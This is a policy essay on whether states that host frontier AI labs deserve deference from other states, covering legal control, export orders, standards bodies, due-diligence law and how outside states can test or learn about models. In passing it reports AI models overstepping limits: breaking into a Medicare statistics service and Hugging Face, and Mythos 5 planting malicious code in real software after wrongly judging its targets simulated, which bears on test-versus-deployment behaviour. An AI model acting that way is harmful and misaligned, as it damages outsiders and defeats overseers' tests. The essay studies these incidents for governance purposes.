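Britain and the Netherlands had to deal with Iceland's financial regulator over Icesave because it supervised Landsbanki, and they would have had to even if it had known nothing about the bank. The United States and China similarly have legal control over their labs. They can also bargain with access to the labs' products, and they may have more influence over international rules. People can easily mistake any of these advantages for expertise, since the same few states tend to have all of them.

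### Legal control

Under international law, officials can't use their powers on another state's territory without its permission. Kenya can ban an OpenAI model at home and fine anyone who sells it there, but it can't send inspectors into OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Only American authorities could search those offices or, if Congress gave them the power, license the company's training runs. The European Commission can likewise fine an American lab that withholds documents, but it would need American help to seize them.

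An agreement to limit what labs train would therefore need the consent of the United States and China, whatever their officials understand about AI. The treaty banning all nuclear tests shows that needing a state's consent can have little to do with respecting its expertise. Under the treaty's 1996 text, it enters into force only after 44 named states ratify it, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors. North Korea is one of the 44, though few governments would take its advice on nuclear safety. The United States and China signed the treaty but never ratified it, so it is still not in force thirty years later.

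Being able to block an agreement doesn't give a state authority over the other parties. If the caretaker of a block of flats has the only key to the boiler room, the tenants need his cooperation to turn off the heating, but that doesn't entitle him to decide how warm their flats should be.

Control matters most in an emergency, because an authority that can't get anything done is not much use. But this only partly helps the home state's case, because its legal control is much weaker in the cases where it needs other states to follow its instructions. If a dangerous model runs only on OpenAI's computers, the American government can have it switched off for everyone, as happened to two Anthropic models under its export order in June 2026. Kenya would need to be told, but it wouldn't need to obey. The American government needs other states to obey when copies of the model are running in data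 centres abroad, where it has much less legal control.

### Bargaining power

A state can also get its way by threatening to withhold something. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain why a few states are well placed to do this. Economic networks tend to grow around hubs. A new bank, for example, wants to join the payment system that other banks already use. Each bank that joins makes the system more attractive to the next, and leaving soon becomes very hard. The companies that build these hubs want efficiency and profit, but a government with legal power over a hub can use it for other purposes.

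Farrell and Newman describe two such uses. A government can make the hub hand over information about the people who use it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where guards could watch every inmate. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the government needs legal power over the hub and suitable laws and agencies at home.

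Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get records from SWIFT's data centre in Virginia. In 2012, after American pressure, the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks. SWIFT is a Belgian company, but Belgium is not a great financial power. Much of the power went to the United States, which had the data centre, the larger financial system and the agencies to make use of them.

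The internet was a different case. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could make American internet companies provide information but lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut other countries off. Until 2026, frontier AI looked more like the internet in this respect. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, using American software remotely from abroad had not generally counted as an export. The June order treated it as one, which gave the American government a chokepoint. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports that other leading developers have since accepted a government right to approve customers for their most advanced systems.

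The panopticon effect gives a state knowledge mostly about the labs' users, which does little to support the claim to expertise. If American officials could read what Kenyan ministries type into ChatGPT, they would learn a lot about Kenya but very little about how OpenAI trained the model.

Bargaining power depends on how much the other side would lose without a deal. Suppose American models are worth $100 million a year to Kenya and free Chinese models would be worth $70 million. Losing access to the American models would then cost Kenya $30 million a year, and it should refuse any American demand that would cost it more than that. If the Chinese models improved until they were worth $95 million, the loss would fall to $5 million. American officials would then have lost most of their bargaining power, even though they knew as much about AI as before.

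Using the threat also encourages other states to find alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Russia, China and Europe, despite Europe's decades of alliance with Washington, built or revived their own systems at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. But a state that switches to Chinese models may only exchange one dependence for another, since Beijing could restrict the next generation.

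None of this gives outside states a duty to comply. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the practice as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, and such an advantage gives Kenya a reason to comply only while the threat lasts. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 that also hit foreign companies, Bruno Le Maire, then France's finance minister, similarly objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". Many European companies left Iran anyway because they feared losing the American market, whether or not they thought Washington was right about Iran.

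### Influence over rules

Large markets influence international rules because foreign companies will change their products to keep selling there. David Bach and Abraham Newman argued in *The European regulatory state and global public policy* (2007) that a government also needs regulatory capacity, meaning expertise, coherence and the legal authority to impose penalties. In 1995, for example, the European Union adopted a law restricting the transfer of personal data to countries without adequate protection, and it had national regulators who could enforce it. The American market was about as large, but the United States had no comparable regulator, and in 2000 it negotiated a special arrangement so that its companies could keep receiving European data.

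On Bach and Newman's account, a state could be home to every frontier lab and still have little influence if its regulator was weak. Their account includes expertise, but it is the expertise of officials, which a government doesn't get just by being home to the labs.

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied what happens when the companies' own experts write the rules. They looked at the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose rules govern company accounts in more than a hundred countries, and at the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which write most international product standards. All three are private. But a World Trade Organization agreement obliges member states to base their product regulations on international standards whenever possible, so a technical committee's decision can become part of Kenyan law.

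For the accounting part of the project, Büthe and Mattli (2008), in *Assessing the IASB*, surveyed finance executives at companies listed on the main stock exchanges of the United States, Britain, Germany and France. They randomly sampled 600 to 800 companies in each country, with larger companies more likely to be chosen. A little over 20 per cent replied, a high rate for busy finance chiefs, for a total of 749 companies, 208 of them American.

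| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Companies already using the IASB's standards | 18% | 84% in Britain, 97% in Germany, 100% in France |
| Executives who thought sending the board comment letters was effective | 93% | 51% |

The Americans were much more confident of being heard, even though few of their companies used the rules. Hosting the board in London did not seem to help the British, since the average answers from the three European countries were very similar. The survey measures what executives believed, and the Americans might have been overconfident. But *The Politics of Setting Standards for Financial Reporting*, a chapter from the same project, concludes that American companies were considerably more successful than European ones at influencing the board.

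Büthe and Mattli argue that to influence international standards, companies need to hear about a proposal early and then speak with one voice. In accounting, American companies had a single national standard-setter that fitted well with the international board, while Europe's bodies were fragmented. In product standards, Europe had well-organised national and regional bodies, America's were poorly suited to the job, and European interests usually won. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (Regulatory Review, 2011), in which Büthe and Mattli summarise surveys of more than 2,000 companies and over 200 interviews, concludes that influence in these bodies does not follow from a state's economic power.

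An earlier survey, conducted in 2001 and 2002, suggests that companies had noticed the difference. It asked companies' standards experts in five countries about product standards. Büthe and Mattli (2010) report in *Standards for global markets* that 87 per cent of the American respondents and 95 per cent of the Europeans expected more standards to be set internationally. The vast majority of the Europeans also thought this should happen, but the Americans were almost evenly split.

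American engineers presumably knew at least as much about manufacturing as American accountants knew about accounting, but the two groups differed in how well their knowledge reached the committee. The frontier labs seem unlikely to take a common position at the moment, because their heads disagree about whether to slow down. Even if they did agree, the influence would belong to the companies. Büthe and Mattli found that governments played little part in these bodies, so the American government might not benefit if American companies prevailed there.

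Influence over a rule is also poor evidence that the rule is right. In 1986, at the request of Japan's new ski manufacturers, a Japanese product safety association adopted a standard that no foreign skis met, on the stated grounds that Japanese snow was different. A better reason to accept a standard is how a committee reached it, such as whether anyone affected could take part and whether it needed broad agreement. Standards bodies usually require large majorities, but Büthe and Mattli note that consumer groups and other non-commercial interests tend to be under-represented.

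Governments' own talks about AI have been even narrower. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven G7 members had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and that at least a hundred states had joined none.

### Duties that come with control

Legal control over the labs may create more duties for the home state than for anyone else. The classic case concerns a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible, which, unlike the American farmers, could regulate the smelter. The tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the harm.

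The International Court of Justice applied a related rule in 1949, after two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The court couldn't establish who had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible anyway, because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning.

In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the court said that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. It also said that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the necessary measures to limit emissions by private companies under its jurisdiction. Due diligence requires a proper effort, so a state that regulates sensibly hasn't breached it merely because some harm occurs. The court expects more of states with greater means.

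This might apply to AI. When one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, only the United States could have required the company to contain its models better beforehand. Australia could ask whether American officials had taken reasonable steps. They might not have, since the US federal government has no general rule requiring labs to report such incidents.

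But the law is less settled than the comparison suggests. The climate opinion is not binding, and it draws on many decades of environmental law. States disagree about whether a similar duty covers computer networks. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule of due diligence in cyberspace. A home state could also argue that nobody could have foreseen what a new kind of model would do. That defence would be fair the first time, but much weaker after a company had published an account of its own models' escape.

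These cases also make premise 2 awkward for a home state to assert. A state's obligations under the harm rule depend partly on what it knew or should have known. If the American government knew everything that OpenAI knew, it would find it very hard to say that an accident had taken it by surprise. If it pleads ignorance after the accident, it can hardly ask for deference on the ground that it knows best. Staying ignorant on purpose wouldn't excuse it either, since due diligence includes making reasonable efforts to find out.

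Political expectations can go further than the law. In *Special Responsibilities* (2012), Mlada Bukovansky, Ian Clark and four co-authors examine the idea that powerful states have duties that others don't, using nuclear weapons, climate change and finance as cases. They argue that states negotiate over these duties, which power alone doesn't settle, and that a powerful state gains legitimacy from its special role only if others accept the arrangement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, recognises five states as having nuclear weapons and in return requires them to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Many other members think the five have neglected this duty while keeping their privileged status.

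That complaint is a useful warning about AI. A home state that accepts special responsibility for its labs may soon ask for special rights in return, and those rights are usually easier to claim than the duties are to enforce.

### Whether those who carry out a rule should have more say

The best case for giving home states some special rights rests on the burden they would bear, not on their knowledge. Suppose the UN General Assembly voted that an inspector must be present at every large training run. Nearly all the inspectors would have to work in the United States and China. Those two governments would have to pass the laws, and their companies would lose time and money. It seems unfair for 150 states with no frontier labs to vote for a rule that wouldn't burden them, and they could also easily vote for a bad one.

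Many International Maritime Organization treaties address this problem by taking effect only when enough states have joined and those states together account for a set share of the world's merchant shipping, measured by tonnage. The main treaty on pollution from ships required 15 states with at least half the tonnage. This gives Panama and Liberia a lot of weight, because shipowners from all over the world register their vessels there. Neither country designed the ships or owns many of them. They have a larger say because their law governs the ships and they are supposed to enforce the rules on board.

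So a home state could ask for a larger say in AI rules without claiming that its officials understand the models better than other states' officials do. It would have a fairly good argument that it should get a larger say because it has to do the work of applying the rules. The accounting survey shows how badly things can go when those who do that work have little say. European companies that had to use the rules felt much less able to change them than American companies, most of which didn't have to use them.

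However, a rule, or the lack of one, can also burden states that don't have to enforce it. If a model shuts down a Barbadian bank, Barbados suffers the consequences of a training run it had no power to inspect. The International Maritime Organization allows for this too, reserving some council seats for states with the largest interest in providing shipping services and others for states with the largest interest in seaborne trade. By the same reasoning, the United States and China might have the larger say over how inspections work, such as who may enter a lab and how inspectors protect trade secrets, but no special vote on how much risk everyone else must live with.

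The two questions overlap. A government could allow inspections in principle and then insist on procedures so restrictive that inspectors would never find anything. Giving home states a larger say over procedure is therefore safer if someone independent can report when the procedure isn't working.

### What other states asked for in Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that couldn't otherwise implement these measures, according to the UN's own news report, carried by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework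 to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another.

The accounts differ on how ambitious Guterres's timetable was. The UN's report says he asked member states to begin discussions, whereas Xinhua and The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) say he wanted a framework in place within about a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so it will be up to his successor to press for either.

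The UN chief told the Security Council the next day that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He had said in Bridgetown that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to the summary of the speech in EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Neither the responsibility nor the voice depends on who knows most about AI.

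Several of his requests would require the home states to use their legal control for other countries' benefit. An independent evaluator could test a published model without permission, but to examine an unreleased one it would need the lab's agreement or an order from the lab's home government. Other countries would need the same to learn about near misses, which leave no victims abroad to notice them.

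Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, went further than Guterres. According to allAfrica, she agreed that a frontier lab should have to pay if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank. She also wanted a "kill switch" that would let her government disconnect the country from a lab's models in an emergency, and said that this should be "a condition of the sale".

A kill switch of this kind would be useful if a model that Barbadian hospitals relied on began to malfunction. It might not stop the attack on the bank, because the agent could be running in Virginia for a customer in Brazil. In that case, the attack would continue even if Barbados disconnected itself from the model. Barbados would need the lab or the American government to stop it, so it would need a promise that they would respond when it asked for help.

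Mottley's demand for payment could be written into contracts even if no treaty covers it. A small country has little bargaining power on its own. Emmanuel Macron suggested in a video message to the summit that companies should have to accept the principles of France's Paris Call on AI security before getting access to markets. If the European Union and a few dozen other countries set the same condition, they would have some bargaining power.

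The American government would probably resist independent oversight, since Trump rejected global AI controls in September. It has the right to refuse to sign a treaty, but its refusal would show only that the framework needs American consent. The refusal would not give Barbados any more reason to think that Washington was right about the risk.

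## Can other states use lab expertise without deferring to the home state?

Barbados can learn about American models without relying on American officials. It could ask the labs for access, pass a law requiring them to disclose information, test models that anyone can download, or consult experts who don't speak for any government. Larger states have tried all of these, with mixed results.

### Asking the labs

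Narayan (2025), Britain's AI minister, said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that the country's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025 in "voluntary collaboration" with their developers. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic worked with British and American testers that year to strengthen the companies' safeguards, and that developers gave the testers deep access to their systems.

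A government that tests AI models gains its own knowledge of them. During a hacking test at the institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people unconnected with the test. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The institute was partly at fault because its test had let the model reach outsiders, but British officials did not have to rely on Washington or Anthropic to learn of the incident.

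They nearly lost this access in September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute, although comparable American organisations did get it, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic didn't publicly explain why. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models.

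A senior American official gave a simpler reason for asking for the first look, which Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes from Politico: "they're American companies". That reason concerns where the labs are, and the official didn't suggest that American testers would do the job better. They might well do it worse, since the British institute has a much larger budget.

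On 12 October Britain announced that its testers would keep their early access after all. Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for this, told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute is more pessimistic, and calls any British AI strategy that relies on the testers' institute for more than two years "unserious".

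The European Union waited longer than that and got less access. On 1 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was about to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed only the meetings. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* explains that Anthropic had made an offer, but the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure. After the American export order of 12 June, the Commission could not announce that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 until 10 September (AFP, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

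When ENISA got access to Mythos 5 after a three-month delay, it could use the model only for defence and didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. OpenAI, by contrast, let ENISA test GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The export order applied only to Anthropic, which explains part of the difference, but negotiations continued for more than two months after the order ended.

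A company that volunteers a model for testing also chooses which version to provide. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA received, and a model with different safeguards may give different results.

An institute that depends on invitations also has a reason not to embarrass whoever invites it. The British institute published its unflattering study of Mythos 5 eleven days after the government announced that access would continue, so it doesn't seem to have been very intimidated. But outsiders can't easily tell what it leaves unpublished. When a member of Parliament asked whether it had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, the government replied that it gave no running commentary on testing (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

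### Requiring disclosure

European law entitles officials to some information that Britain can only request. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must document the model's design, training methods, data and computing power, and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must also publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the largest models must assess risks, report serious incidents and protect the model weights from theft.

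A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. A company that follows it sends the AI Office its safety framework, and then a report on each new model that explains what risks the company found and why it considers them acceptable. The company also has deadlines for reporting incidents. For example, it has two days to report that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five to report a serious security breach, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act.

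Officials could learn little of this by testing a model, but the Act has gaps. It exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, so it's unclear whether it would have covered the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic could also dispute whether Mythos is on the European market, because it offers Mythos only to approved organisations. But Fable 5 is the same underlying model and is on general sale in Europe, so the Commission can probably apply the Act to that model anyway.

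The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out its evaluations. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in the spring that once these powers took effect, the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos if it needed to, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA got access five weeks after they took effect, but by agreement, and the Commission hasn't said whether the threat of enforcement helped. There is still little evidence of how well the law works against a lab that refuses, and the AI Office began enforcement with a team of only 36.

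The most likely threat to this route is political. TNW reports that the Commission has agreed to cut back parts of the Act to help European competitiveness, and that the United States increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade dispute. A lab could also stop selling in Europe, but it would give up a very large market.

The benefits for Kenya are mostly indirect. The Act obliges European officials to protect companies' trade secrets, so they can't simply forward what they receive. If they summarise it, Kenya faces the same questions about Brussels that it had about Washington. Kenya could pass its own version of the Act, but a lab would lose little by leaving the country, so Kenya would probably need to act with a larger group of countries.

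### Making the labs sign

Governments and AI companies signed the same declaration at a meeting Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026 (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Accounts of who signed differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the next day, counts six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies. The Dutch government's list, in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists, while the United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither, although Bessent joined the discussion.

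The companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training. The labs made these promises to foreign governments, with no role for their home state. If the Dutch list is right, Sierra Leone can now ask OpenAI directly whether it is keeping these promises.

The declaration cannot make OpenAI answer. Stanciuc reports that it sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which presumably lets the company judge what is appropriate. The signatories only recognise the value of sharing timely information on incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

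Two of the commitments could be more useful. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Anyone will be able to check whether they have done so. Governments also committed to offer confidential channels for employees who want to report serious risks, so an engineer could tell officials things that her managers would rather hide. But an American engineer who told a French official about an unreleased model might break her contract, and possibly export law.

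### Testing a published model

The British and American testing bodies assessed China's Kimi K3 without relying on the Chinese government's account of it. Besides the simulated network, they used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a flaw in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable at hacking among models with published weights. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

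Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models had managed six and seven out of ten. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If Kimi K3's true rate were 30 per cent, it would succeed at most once in about 15 per cent of ten-attempt trials. The network also had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that it could break into a well-protected company.

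The comparison makes American models look more dangerous than they are in ordinary customers' hands, because the testers switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal in Nairobi might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model with its safeguards on. This difference matters to Kenya, which would not learn of it from a headline about which country's models are ahead.

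The testers don't explain how they got access. Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 27 July, and the testers published on 23 July, so they may well have used a copy running on someone else's computers. They say the hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights. The British institute had planned to run fuller tests once that happened (UK AISI).

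Neither Moonshot nor Beijing can take the model back after publication, but they can keep the next one private. A reader might also suspect the testers of bias, because the American centre works for a government that wants its own companies to win. The British institute's involvement reduces that concern a little, and rerunning the public tests would reduce it more. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running even a heavily compressed copy requires well over a terabyte of specialised memory. Kenya could rent the necessary machines or share the cost with its neighbours.

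### Borrowing the experts

The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, used industry's knowledge without relying on companies' home governments to pass it on. They set up a Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to advise on which ozone-depleting chemicals the world could stop using, and how soon. Governments nominate many of the panel's experts, but the experts serve in a personal capacity and don't take instructions from them. Many have worked for companies that made or used the chemicals.

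Those experts knew things that officials didn't. Fire-protection specialists reported that much of the halon gas in fire extinguishers escaped through tests, training and leaks, so users could cut emissions sharply while still using it to fight fires. Engineers from electronics companies found that they could clean many circuit boards with water instead of ozone-destroying solvents, or stop cleaning them at all.

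Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that companies sent good people to the panel because the work was useful to them. The treaty was going to restrict the chemicals anyway, and an engineer on the panel could bring home her competitors' solutions. The companies' interests also differed. A chemical manufacturer might exaggerate how hard its product was to replace, but its customers wanted a cheap substitute. The arrangement didn't remove all bias. When governments later phased out the pesticide methyl bromide, critics complained that some experts were too close to the farmers who wanted to keep it.

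The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI copies some of this design. It has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The members include two American university researchers and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

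The American vote didn't remove the panel's American members or stop them from contributing. The panel's bigger weakness is its limited access to information. It assesses existing research, but much of what governments want to know is in company files. A member from a lab would usually have signed a confidentiality agreement, so she could contribute her judgement but not her employer's test results. Labs also lack the motive that chemical companies had. No treaty is about to restrict their products, so they would gain little by solving a shared problem in front of their competitors.

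An experienced researcher's judgement could still be valuable. If an American official told Kenya that a model was safe because it had refused every dangerous request in a test, she could explain why that is weak evidence, without revealing anything confidential.

### Inspectors who do research

A panel that meets a few times a year can't keep up with a laboratory. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, a 1946 proposal to the State Department for international control of atomic energy, argued that even full-time inspectors would fall behind unless they did research themselves. David Lilienthal led the American advisers who wrote it, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and Dean Acheson chaired the committee above them.

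The group thought that a promise by countries not to build bombs, checked by international inspectors, would fail. Uranium plants for power stations and for weapons have a lot in common, so an inspector would have to judge what a plant's operators meant to do with it. He would need to understand the technology at least as well as they did, and to recognise a new method that nobody had described to him. But people that good want to build things, and few would spend their careers inspecting other people's plants, so an agency that only inspected would end up with inspectors who were easy to fool.

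The group therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to own the uranium and run the dangerous plants. Its scientists would stay competent by doing the leading work. Inspection would also be simpler, because anyone else found mining or enriching uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever their reasons.

The plan failed for other reasons. The version Bernard Baruch presented to the UN in June 1946 removed the veto over punishing violators, and the Soviet Union objected to letting the United States keep its bombs while other countries opened their territory to inspection.

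Later experience partly supports the argument about competence. In 1991 inspectors in Iraq photographed lorries carrying away large metal objects. American specialists recognised them as parts of a calutron, a uranium-separation machine that the United States had used during the Second World War and then largely abandoned. Someone who knew the technology only from current textbooks might not have recognised them.

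An international AI body with its own researchers would gain similar skills. It might notice that a lab had measured the wrong thing, or invent a test that the labs hadn't prepared for. But to do leading work in the 1946 group's sense, it would have to train frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that staying at the frontier costs between 2 and 3.5 times as much each year as it did the year before. At the lower rate, a budget that covered one frontier model in 2026 would cover a sixteenth of one in 2030. The body would also be one more organisation building dangerous systems, whereas the Atomic Development Authority was supposed to replace other organisations doing dangerous atomic work.

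It would be much cheaper for a body funded by several governments to research testing than to train frontier models. The British institute is some evidence that this works, since it has recruited capable people without training such models. Its funders could still underfund a body like this, and the labs' home states could deny it access to the labs. Many of its researchers would probably come from American companies and might bring their former employers' assumptions with them.

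The 1946 report also gives a home state reason to share what it knows rather than ask others to take its word. The United States then had a near-monopoly on the relevant knowledge, but the group wrote that other governments could not sensibly discuss the plan until they understood some of the science, so the United States would have to release some information at the start and more as the system took shape.

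| Route | What an outside state can learn | Who can cut it off | What may still distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Its own test results, sometimes before release | The lab or its home state | The lab chooses the version; testers may fear losing access |
| European disclosure duties | Training methods, risk reports, serious incidents | The EU, by weakening the law; a lab, by leaving the market | Companies write most of the documents |
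| The Paris Call | Whatever signatories choose to publish | Any signatory, by ignoring it | Companies judge what is appropriate |
| Tests of published models | What the model can do | Nobody, once the weights are out | The testers' own interests and methods |
| Expert panels | Informed judgement of evidence | Employers, through confidentiality; governments, through funding | Experts' ties to industry |
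| An international research body | Its own tests and methods | Its funders; home states, for unreleased models | Staff drawn from a few companies |

### Depending on a company instead

A government that stops relying on Washington and starts relying on OpenAI may gain nothing, because OpenAI is trying to sell it something and no voter can remove OpenAI's managers. The switch might even leave Kenya worse off, since Kenya has an embassy in Washington and can complain to American diplomats.

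The objection is sound if the government simply believes what the company tells it, but much weaker if the company provides a model that the government can test. Take the earlier example of 1,000 models, and suppose a lab hides 40 per cent of its bad results. A model it calls safe then has a 17 per cent chance of being dangerous. Suppose Kenya also has its own testers, who are right only 80 per cent of the time but make their mistakes independently of the lab. If Kenya admits only the models that both call safe, the chance of danger falls to about 5 per cent, almost as low as if the lab had been honest. Kenya can therefore catch most of what the lab hides without matching the lab's expertise, though its testers will also turn away 132 harmless models.

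If the lab supplies the tests, or prepares a special version of the model for the testers, their mistakes will no longer be independent. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often treated real targets as part of a simulation, so testers also may not know whether a model would behave the same way outside the test.

Labs also compete with each other, while governments on the same side of a dispute may not. Amazon reported a weakness in Anthropic's model, and Anthropic ran the same requests on OpenAI's and Moonshot's models. Amazon and Anthropic each had their own reasons, but outsiders learned more than any of the companies would have told them about its own product. Even a government with no access can compare what the companies publish. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a Norwegian research centre, compares the technical report for the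 two models with four earlier Anthropic reports and with reports from OpenAI and Google, to see how transparent and verifiable they are.

Kenya can also drop a company more easily than it can end its relationship with the United States. If OpenAI misleads it, Kenya can buy from Anthropic or download a Chinese model. This gives Kenya some protection, although all the American companies answer to the same government.

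### When the home state says no

The American government can close several of these routes. In June it cut off Anthropic's foreign users with an export order, and in September a request was enough. OpenAI also restricted the release of a new model in June at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). For an unreleased model on American computers, nothing described here would reliably overcome a firm American refusal.

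But refusing has drawbacks, particularly where European law applies. American export controls can cover technical information as well as products, so the American government could forbid Anthropic to send European regulators documents about how it trained a model. Anthropic would then have to break American law, break European law or stop selling the model in Europe. An administration that wants the world to use American AI would be reluctant to force that choice.

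A refusal to let other states test a model can be as informative as silence about a test result. American officials may have an innocent reason for refusing, such as wanting to patch American systems first, but that should require only a short delay. Other states could agree in advance to treat any model their own testers haven't examined as untested, and to keep it out of hospitals and power stations until they have.

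Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access before they need them, and pool resources with neighbours. Some pooling has begun. Britain issued a joint statement with Germany on AI safety in June 2026 and agreed to work more closely with Australia's new institute in May (UK AISI lists both). If one of these countries loses access, another may still have some, and a home state that wanted to exclude them all would have to quarrel with several allies at once.
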